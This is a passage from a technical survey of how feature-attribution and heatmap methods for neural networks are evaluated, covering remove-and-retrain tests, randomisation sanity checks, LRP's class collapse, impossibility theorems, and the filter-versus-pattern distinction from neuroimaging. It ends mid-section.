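Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this objection is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and their unfamiliar look caused most of the drop in accuracy.

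Their own test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked share. It then trains five networks from scratch and averages their accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. The table gives the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels replaced.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
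| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every rectifier during the backward pass. VarGrad uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

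One weakness of ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original network recognises a bird only by its beak. A faithful heatmap marks the beak, but once the beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the wings, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide an effect, and recommend removing different shares of the pixels to find where accuracy drops.

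The shape of the area removed from an image can also reveal its class. If the missing pixels form the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird from that outline. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this leak of class information strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces the leak and needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

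*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring a finished heatmap improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. This seems to happen because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing a random 90% of the pixels left an accuracy of 62.0%, but removing a random rectangle of the same size left 5.3%. This makes the table above harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of the gap may come from the shape of the selected regions.

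Another solution is to train the model on the kinds of interventions used in the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and the model's training included such interventions. If a language model was trained on masked text, masking a token is a fair test of that same model. This helps only people who control the training.

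### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. For the image network Inception v3, this took 17 steps. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but those of guided backpropagation did not.

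For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the results depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute values stayed correlated, and the bird in the photograph remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still shows its outlines.

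In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could have taken the heatmap for a sensible explanation. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images very similar to some heatmaps.

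In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that this kind of test can't rank methods. They show that pure noise gets an excellent result. The test often uses SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local structure. Two independent noise images have almost no structure in common, so methods with noisy heatmaps, such as the gradient, have an advantage.

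Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's structure in place. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them. Neurons that were strongly active also tend to stay influential. Suppose one neuron is five times as active as another, and both feed a neuron above through random weights. If the stronger one makes a positive contribution, the chance that the weaker one contributes more is only about 6%. Many networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

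Finally, they ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the 30 highest-scoring patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation.

Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check, since a heatmap that does not react at all to the network's weights can't explain them. But the result can depend on the code and the images used. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the earlier code that kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed the check when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating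 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT and every method that leaves the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation.

### Why some rules lose sight of the class

Sixt and colleagues found that several LRP rules also gave nearly the same heatmap after randomisation, and explained why. Their explanation also covers problems in intact networks, such as the practically identical LRP heatmaps for the zebra and the elephant in the first section.

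Passing relevance down through a layer means multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix of shares. Under the positive-weights rule, no share is negative. Take a network with two neurons in each layer, where each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. Apart from a factor of 1/3, the matrix is

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each column shows where one upper neuron sends its relevance. Let the two neurons at the top stand for "cat" and "dog". Their columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Three such layers multiply the matrix by itself twice, which gives

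[[14, 13], [13, 14]]

apart from a factor of 1/27. The cosine is now 364/365 = 0.997. An explanation of "cat" gives the two bottom neurons 52% and 48% of the relevance, and an explanation of "dog" gives them 48% and 52%. With more layers, both approach an even split.

A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one. Such a matrix produces the same relevance pattern at the bottom whatever enters at the top, and only the pattern's strength or overall sign can vary. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices approach rank one even if every layer has a different matrix, as long as the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two perpendicular columns. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the old columns, so it lies within the cone they span. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, the columns of [[1, −1], [1,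 1]] are perpendicular and remain so in every power of the matrix.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues started with different random relevances in an upper layer and checked how similar they had become near the input. They also used the positive-weights rule on VGG-16 to make heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. When both heatmaps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, they differed by only 0.000371.

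| Rule or method | Does it lose the class? |
|---|---|
| Positive-weights rule (α = 1, β = 0), deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Yes, by the theorem |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in measurements |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of basic and alpha-beta rules | Partly on VGG-16; still a problem on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule, DeepLIFT | No |
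| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | No |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | No |

Excitation Backprop is a separate method that uses the positive-weights rule. The epsilon rule with a small ε stays close to the basic rule, so it should be safe as well. The theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule, because that rule's shares can be negative.

Contrastive LRP subtracts the heatmap of one class from that of another, which magnifies the small difference that remains but doesn't stop the collapse. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that the insensitivity comes from an alignment that builds up from layer to layer. On this account, heatmaps change once a change to the weights destroys the alignment.

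The rank-one result seems to conflict with LRP's success in removal tests. LRP probably succeeds in these tests because most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class, so a heatmap that marks whatever activates the network will usually mark the right object. Sixt and colleagues give a similar reason why the problem went unnoticed for so long. They add that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and nothing in the image is evidence for another class.

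### The impossibility theorem

Users often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large group of methods this reading can be no better than a guess. The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
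2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The question concerns a limited range around the feature's current value, and some of the baseline lies outside that range.
4. The model could be any member of a rich class. For every behaviour one might ask about within the range, the class contains models that behave this way there and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

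Now take any two behaviours, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". Suppose someone has a procedure for telling them apart that uses only the attribution. Its sensitivity is the probability of reporting a fall when the output does fall, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting one when the output rises, both for the least favourable model in the class. Then

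specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the model already reaches equality.

An example with one feature, whose value is 1 and baseline is 0, illustrates the idea behind the proof. Model A computes f(t) = t. Model B computes 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises model A's output and lowers model B's. Linearity extends the construction to one feature among many.

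The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients. It applies when attributions are used to decide whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some quantity (recourse), or to check whether the output reacts to a spurious feature such as a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from practice, a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

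The theorem as stated doesn't cover LRP, because LRP isn't complete in this sense, but that doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a network computes model B as 3 · ReLU(t) − 4 · ReLU(t − 0.5), the basic rule gives t a score of −1, which has the right sign for a small change. The positive-weights rule gives t a score of 1, the same as for model A.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The result also holds on average for some very simple models. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, and a suitable baseline, the sign of the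 score disagrees with the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

Another objection, which is correct, is that Shapley values and integrated gradients measure a contribution relative to a baseline and were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. The theorem shows that the scores don't predict this effect, which many users want to know. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong as contributions.

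All the usual methods still work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. Further assumptions about the data or the training could also rule out the problematic models. One can also always query the model directly. In an example with ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 evaluations detect a reaction to the watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

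*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for strongly correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then order them differently for different models, so it can't also be stable from one model to the next unless it leaves their order open. The paper gives a four-line proof and a version in the computer-checked language Lean.

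### Data with known answers

Researchers can avoid much of the argument over removal by building data for which they know the right answer. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four contained the signal that determined the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all twelve.

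But the model may not use the same features that carry the signal. All 16 features contained a shared noise term, so a linear model can use the other twelve to cancel noise in the first four. Removing those twelve from such a model makes its predictions worse, though whether they deserve credit for this is a separate dispute.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses labels defined by logical relations between inputs and includes only models that reach 100% accuracy. There isn't always a single correct attribution here either. If the label is "A or B" and both are true, crediting A, B or both is defensible. Averaged over many measures, the best methods were integrated gradients, the model's own attention weights, and LRP-Rollout, one of four versions of LRP in the comparison.

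### Manipulated heatmaps

The impossibility theorem also suggests how to manipulate an attribution. Suppose a model outputs the value t of a single feature, and t is always above 0.5 in real cases. The model's owner replaces the output with max(t, 1 − t), which is the same in every real case. For an input of t = 1 and a baseline of t = 0, integrated gradients now gives the feature a score of zero, because the output is 1 at both points. An auditor who relied on the score would conclude that the feature contributes nothing.

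Sixt and colleagues cite two demonstrations that explanations can be manipulated. Viering and colleagues changed Grad-CAM's explanations at will by slightly modifying the network's architecture. Slack and colleagues built a classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to reveal. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, so a classifier that can distinguish these from real inputs can process them differently. LRP violates implementation invariance, so a model's owner could rewrite the network to change its LRP heatmaps without changing its predictions.

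Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that altered explanations by manipulating the input instead of the model. A heatmap is therefore weak evidence when the person who supplies the model has a reason to hide something, even if the method works well on ordinary networks.

### Whether heatmaps help people

A faithful heatmap may still be useless to the person who looks at it. Controlled studies test this by showing heatmaps to only one of two groups and asking both to predict the network's output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues did this in 2020 with LRP heatmaps of photographs. The heatmaps helped participants notice some of the features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. This is unsurprising, since an attribution doesn't provide a rule for predicting the next output. Asking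 people whether they find a heatmap convincing is therefore no substitute for measuring what they can do with it.

### LRP in recent benchmarks

LRP continues to do well in removal tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares attribution methods on large models trained on the gene activity of individual cells, two of them based on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The test masks genes in order of their scores, and LRP was the most faithful method on every model. The researchers wrote separate propagation rules for each model.

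The result agrees with those for AttnLRP on language models, where LRP also did best in most removal tests but correlated poorly with leave-one-out on short texts. In the tests with logical relations, only one version of LRP was among the best three methods, so a good result for one set of rules doesn't show that another set will do well. A removal test also can't show whether the rules distinguish between two classes if each input has only one obvious class.

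## Signal and distractor, filter and pattern

A model can give a large weight to an input that contains no information about the target. In the synthetic data with 16 features described above, a linear model could use the twelve uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. Neuroimaging researchers had already encountered this problem. They record brain activity in many channels at once, such as electrodes on the scalp, and train a classifier to distinguish two mental states. They often interpreted the classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain the two states differ.

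Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that this map can have large weights at channels without the signal and small weights at channels with it. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. The same weights are fine for a brain-computer interface, which only has to recognise the mental state.

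### Forward and backward models

A forward model describes how the data x arise from a signal s:

x = a · s + ε

The vector a is the pattern (in earlier sections, a stood for activations). Each entry gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one channel. The term ε contains everything else, such as measurement noise, heartbeats and brain activity unrelated to the task. A backward model goes the other way and estimates the signal from the data:

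ŝ = wᵀx = Σ_i w_i x_i

The vector w is the filter. Linear classifiers are backward models, and so is a single neuron before its rectifier. A good filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so its weights usually differ from the pattern, which would be the best filter if amplifying the signal were the only task.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two channels and two classes. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in both classes has the covariance matrix

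Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The channel x₂ has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them. But its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in x₁. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which is the optimal classifier for data of this kind, multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix by the difference between the class means:

w = (1/0.063) · [[0.15, 0.30], [0.30, 1.02]] · (3, 0) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

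These weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the other.

The score x₁ + k·x₂ shows why. The distance between the class means is 3 for every k, but the variance of the noise is 1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k². This variance is lowest at k = 2, where it is 0.42. Compared with using x₁ alone, setting k = 2 raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92 and, if the classes are equally common, lowers the error rate from about 7% to about 1%. The weight on x₂ is therefore correct for prediction, but it does not mean that the classes differ in x₂.

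### Turning a filter into a pattern

The pattern that belongs to a filter should account for everything in the data that varies linearly with ŝ. The remainder ε must then be uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides of x = a·ŝ + ε with ŝ gives

cov[x, ŝ] = a · var(ŝ) + cov[ε, ŝ] = a · var(ŝ)

Because ŝ is wᵀx, the left side also equals Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data. Therefore

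a = Σ_x w / var(ŝ)

In the example, multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 for x₁ and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for x₂. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the classes. (The covariance matrix of the two classes pooled together gives 2.67 instead of 0.42, but the zero remains.)

Each entry of the pattern is the slope one gets by regressing a channel on ŝ. Haufe and colleagues prove that every filter has exactly one such pattern. For several signals extracted at once, the filters form the columns of a matrix W and the patterns the columns of

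A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals.

For LDA, the conversion undoes the multiplication by the inverse covariance matrix and returns the difference between the class means. For ordinary least-squares regression, it returns the covariance of each channel with the target. In both cases, one can compute the same pattern one channel at a time without training a classifier. This equivalence is only approximate for classifiers with regularisation, which penalises complicated weights, or with other loss functions. It also matters for the directions that represent human concepts inside a network.

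### How far the weights can mislead

To measure the size of the error, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They trained logistic regression classifiers with and without regularisation, then compared several maps with the true pattern.

| Map of the 64 channels | Correlation with the true pattern |
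|---|---|
| Weights, no regularisation | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that favours few nonzero weights | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on large weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from any of the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The map from a classifier with few nonzero weights was still much worse than the patterns, even though such a classifier looks easier to interpret. All three sets of weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor and no signal. They were so stable across the data sets that a significance test would have confirmed the false finding.

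Haufe and colleagues ran another check on real brain activity, extracting five components of the alpha rhythm from a recording of a person resting with closed eyes. Electrical activity spreads from the brain to the scalp in a known, linear way, so they could test whether a single source in the brain could have produced a given map. The best-fitting source reproduced the pattern maps with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filter maps with a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.56.

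Converting a filter into a pattern can't fix a bad classifier. If the extracted signal still contains noise, the pattern will highlight channels that contain only noise, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The conversion also can't separate two brain processes that always rise and fall together. Nonlinear models usually have no such conversion formula, but Haufe and colleagues suggest regressing the data on the model's output as a substitute.

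### The same error in attributions

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, found it striking that explanations of neural networks relied mainly on the gradient, which neuroimaging researchers considered unsuitable for interpretation. Kindermans and several co-authors developed the argument in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). It starts from linear models, on the grounds that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work on the simplest ones. The example has two inputs:

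x = (1, 0) · y + (1, 1) · e

The model has to predict the number y. The signal, (1, 0)·y, appears only in x₁. The distractor, (1, 1)·e, adds the same unrelated amount e to both inputs. To recover y, a filter must give 1 when applied to (1, 0) and 0 when applied to (1, 1). Only w = (1, −1) does both.

The direction of this filter depends on the distractor. If the distractor were (1, 2)·e, the filter would be (1, −0.5), even with the same signal. If the signal were (2, 0)·y instead, the filter would be (0.5, −0.5), half as long as the original but pointing the same way. The gradient of a linear model is its filter, so here a gradient heatmap mainly shows how to cancel the distractor.

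The basic rule of LRP gives each input the product of its value and its weight, which is (y + e, −e).

| y | e | Input x | Output | Basic rule | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 10 | (11, 10) | 1 | (11, −10) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The output and the signal are the same in all three rows, but the basic rule's scores change with the distractor. In the last row, x₂ gets all the credit although it contains no information about y. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same scores.

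In the forward pass, the neuron adds its two products, (y + e) and −e, so the distractor e cancels. The basic rule scores each product separately, before e cancels. Checking conservation doesn't reveal the problem, because the scores sum to 1 in every row.

The last column shows the weights multiplied by the estimated signal, which is the pattern times the output, (1, 0)·y. It is (1, 0) for every value of e. Treating (3, −2) as an error assumes that an input used only to cancel noise deserves no credit. That assumption is disputable because the model does use x₂.

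### Choosing a root means estimating the distractor

In deep Taylor decomposition, the score of an input depends on its distance from a root point x̃, where the neuron's sum is zero. For this linear model the scores are

R_i = w_i · (x_i − x̃_i), with wᵀx̃ = 0

The distractor satisfies the same condition, since the filter cancels it. Choosing a root therefore amounts to estimating the distractor, and the difference x − x̃ is the corresponding estimate of the signal. Kindermans and colleagues used this correspondence to work out what each propagation rule assumes about the data. For y = 1, the assumptions lead to these scores:

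| Rule | Assumed signal | Root for e = 2 | Scores for e = 2 | Scores for e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | The whole input | (0, 0) | (3, −2) | (11, −10) |
| w² rule | The part along the weights | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | The part along the pattern | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

When e = 2, the true distractor is (2, 2), which only the pattern recovers. The w² rule does not depend on e, but it assigns half the relevance to x₂.

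The positive-weights rule would also give (1, 0) for the inputs in this table, but only because x₂ has a negative weight. In the neuroimaging example, where the weights were (1, 2), an input of (1.5, 0.3) produces an output of 2.1. The positive-weights rule assigns 0.6 of this to the uninformative channel, while the pattern assigns that channel nothing.

This partly answers Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the theory offers no principled way to choose a root, because the choice now follows from the data. Their objection to roots that depend on the input still applies, because the pattern's root also depends on it.

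### Estimating the signal in a real network

In a trained network, nobody knows the true signal of each neuron. *Learning how to explain neural networks* therefore proposes a way to compare estimators. If S(x) is the estimated signal, the remainder x − S(x) should contain no information about the neuron's output. The measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is the weight vector that best predicts the neuron's output from the remainder, and least-squares regression can find it. A value of 1 means no linear prediction is possible, so the estimator has captured all the signal that is linearly related to the output.

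Suppose y and e in the toy example are independent and have equal variance. If one assumes that the signal lies along the weights, the estimated signal is (y/2, −y/2) and the remainder is (y/2 + e, y/2 + e). The remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ is 0.55. With the pattern, the remainder is (e, e) and ρ is 1. One can't use ρ to assess the basic rule, because that rule treats the whole input as signal and leaves no remainder.

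The linear estimator assumes that the signal is always a multiple of one direction, S(x) = a·wᵀx. Setting the covariance between the remainder and the output y to zero gives

a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

which is the neuroimaging formula for a single signal.

A rectifier makes this less suitable, because a neuron's input may vary differently when its sum is positive than when it is negative. The two-regime estimator therefore computes one pattern for positive sums and another for negative sums. The pattern for positive sums is

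a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

where E₊ is the average over the inputs for which the sum is positive and E is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1.

A small example shows how the linear and two-regime estimators differ. Suppose a neuron with weights (1, 1) receives (y, 0) when y is positive and (0, y) when y is negative, with y distributed symmetrically around zero. The linear estimator mixes the two regimes and gives the pattern (0.5, 0.5). The two-regime estimator gives (1, 0) for positive y, which is correct because x₂ is always zero when the neuron is active.

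### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

The paper turns these patterns into two explanation methods, both of which are modified gradient computations. PatternNet replaces the weights w in the backward pass with the patterns a₊. The result is an estimate of the signal in the input, in the same units as the input, so for a photograph one can display it as a colour image. PatternAttribution uses the products w_i·a₊_i instead, which gives each pixel's contribution to the output:

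R_i←k = w_ik · a₊_ik · R_k

This corresponds to deep Taylor decomposition with a root in the direction of the pattern. The products for each neuron sum to 1, so an active neuron passes on all its relevance, while an inactive one passes on none. Biases receive no relevance because they don't vary with the output.

If the signal is (2, 0)·y and the filter is (0.5, −0.5), PatternNet gives (2, 0) for y = 1 and PatternAttribution gives (1, 0). For a linear model, each method's map differs between inputs only in overall strength. In a deep network, the input affects the shape of the map only by determining which neurons are active and which inputs the max-pooling layers select.

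Kindermans and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a forerunner of these methods. They found that a learned direction would have given the same explanation for every input, so they restricted it to the active inputs of each neuron. On handwritten digits, the basic rule's heatmaps were crisp for clean images but degraded as noise was added, while the new rule's changed much less. However, the new rule gave more relevance to the background next to a digit than to the digit itself. The researchers considered this reasonable, citing the gap at the top of a 4, but they had no known correct explanations to test it against.

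### The experiments on VGG-16

*Learning how to explain neural networks* tested the estimators on VGG-16. The researchers computed the patterns from one half of the ImageNet training images and the vectors v from the other half. They measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images, so an estimator could not score well just by overfitting its training data.

In the higher layers, assuming that the signal lies along the weights did little better than choosing random directions, while the learned patterns captured much more of the signal. This suggests that the difference between filter and pattern, which the toy example deliberately exaggerates, is also large in a real network. The result doesn't show that the patterns produce better heatmaps, because ρ is measured for each neuron separately and an attribution combines thousands of neurons.

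The researchers therefore also ran an image degradation test, a form of pixel flipping that replaces patches with their average colour. The two-regime estimator caused the fastest drop in the network's confidence. The linear estimator did poorly, worse even than the basic rule's assumption that everything is signal. This is probably because the linear estimator includes inputs for which the neuron is inactive, as in the small case above.

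The comparison covered few rival methods. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) repeated the degradation test with VGG-16 on the same 50,000 images, using ready-made patterns and more competitors. PatternAttribution clearly beat gradient times input and integrated gradients, but did only about as well as guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad with squared gradients, and two variants of integrated gradients that average over noise or over many baselines. Guided backpropagation needs no training data and is not based on the theory of signal and distractor, so a good result in this test only weakly supports that theory.

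### Flat regions and collapsing directions

Schwarzenberg and Castle also combined the distractor example with 1 − ReLU(1 − z), the function used earlier to show how gradients can fail. They let z = x₁ − x₂ and added the same noise to both inputs. If z = 2 and the distractor is 2, the input is (4, 2) and the output is 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| PatternAttribution | 0 | 0 |
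| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2 | −1 |
| Pattern-guided integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |

PatternAttribution fails here in the same way as the gradient, and integrated gradients assigns relevance to the distractor in x₂. The combined method averages PatternAttribution's modified gradients along the path from the baseline, and it performed best in the degradation test. However, it multiplies this average by the input, so the distractor in x₁ affects the attribution again. With a distractor of 10, x₁ would score 6 although the signal and the output are unchanged.

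More seriously, Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution also fails the randomisation check. When they randomised VGG-16 from the top down, the heatmaps kept nearly the same structure, and randomising the last layer only reversed their sign.

For PatternNet, the cause is the formula for the pattern, which multiplies a weight vector by the covariance matrix and so pulls it towards the direction in which the data vary most. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their patterns are proportional to (9, 1) and (9, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If this happens in every layer, the explanation soon points in almost the same direction regardless of the class. In nearly all layers of VGG-16, the strongest direction in the matrix of patterns was more than six times as strong as the next.

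Sixt and colleagues concede that converging on a single direction may be desirable for PatternNet, if that direction is the signal. They have no proof of convergence for PatternAttribution, whose products of weights and patterns are harder to analyse. In their measurements it also converged, though more slowly than PatternNet, but they used only one set of patterns.

### Why few people use the method on current models

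Each neuron's pattern is computed separately from those of other neurons. The full neuroimaging formula contains the factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹, which separates correlated signals, but the single-neuron formula omits it. Suppose one neuron extracts x₁ and another extracts x₂, and the inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The full formula gives the first neuron the pattern (1, 0), whereas the single-neuron formula gives it (1, 0.8). PatternAttribution removes the error in this case because the neuron's weight on x₂ is zero, but PatternNet does not.

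The method also needs a pass through the training data to compute the patterns, so people who have only the finished model can't use it. It was designed for networks made of fixed weighted sums, rectifiers and max-pooling. Alber, whose software library iNNvestigate includes both methods, describes LSTMs and attention as a challenge for most methods that propagate explanations backwards. Attention is especially difficult for this method because it has no fixed filter for which to learn a pattern. None of the transformer methods described earlier relies on patterns.

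A fixed pattern also works badly if the signal moves. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests attribution methods on artificial images in which small geometric shapes determine the class, so the relevant pixels are known. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well when the task was linear but less well on most of the nonlinear ones. They did worst when the shapes could appear in different places and orientations.

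Both methods now serve mostly as points of comparison, while the covariance conversion itself remains in use. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply it to one prediction at a time, in a method called PatternLocal. It takes the linear model that a method such as LIME fits near the input and converts its weights into a pattern, using training examples that resemble the input:

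a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var(ỹ) + λ)

Here ỹ is the output of the linear model, closer examples count more in the covariance and variance, and λ keeps the result stable when there are few of them. The method does not propagate anything layer by layer, so it works with any type of network.

Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. A suitable classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the input (2, 1, 1), its gradient is (2, 1, −1), so x₃ appears to matter as much as x₂. The conversion gives a pattern proportional to (2, 1, 0).

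That calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although Gjølbye and colleagues present it as valid for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples look almost uncorrelated, so the formula returns the gradient. If the neighbourhood is very large, the pattern no longer describes the network's behaviour near this input. The neighbourhood's size therefore determines how much of the distractor the method removes.

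On the nonlinear *XAI-TRIS* tasks, PatternLocal came closer to the known answers than the other attribution methods. But when the shapes moved and the noise was correlated between neighbouring pixels, two simple edge filters that ignore the network did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on validation images with known answers, which users with real data don't have. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with each other, as brain scans usually do but ordinary photographs don't.

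## Whether an explanation should credit features that only cancel noise

Pattern-based methods give no credit to an input that a model uses only to cancel noise. That choice needs a defence, because such an input does affect the output. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target but improves predictions by helping remove noise from another feature. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Age alone then doesn't help predict who has the disease. But blood pressure also rises with age, so a model predicts better if it compares each reading with what is normal for the patient's age.

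If the disease were more common among older people, age would be a confounder instead, influencing both the disease and blood pressure. A shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, is also associated with the label in the training data, but has no valid link to the task. An attribution score doesn't distinguish between suppressors, confounders and shortcuts, even though a developer would want to stop a model from relying on the watermark, whereas removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

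### The argument from statistical association

Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and their colleagues have developed the case against crediting suppressors over several papers. It runs as follows:

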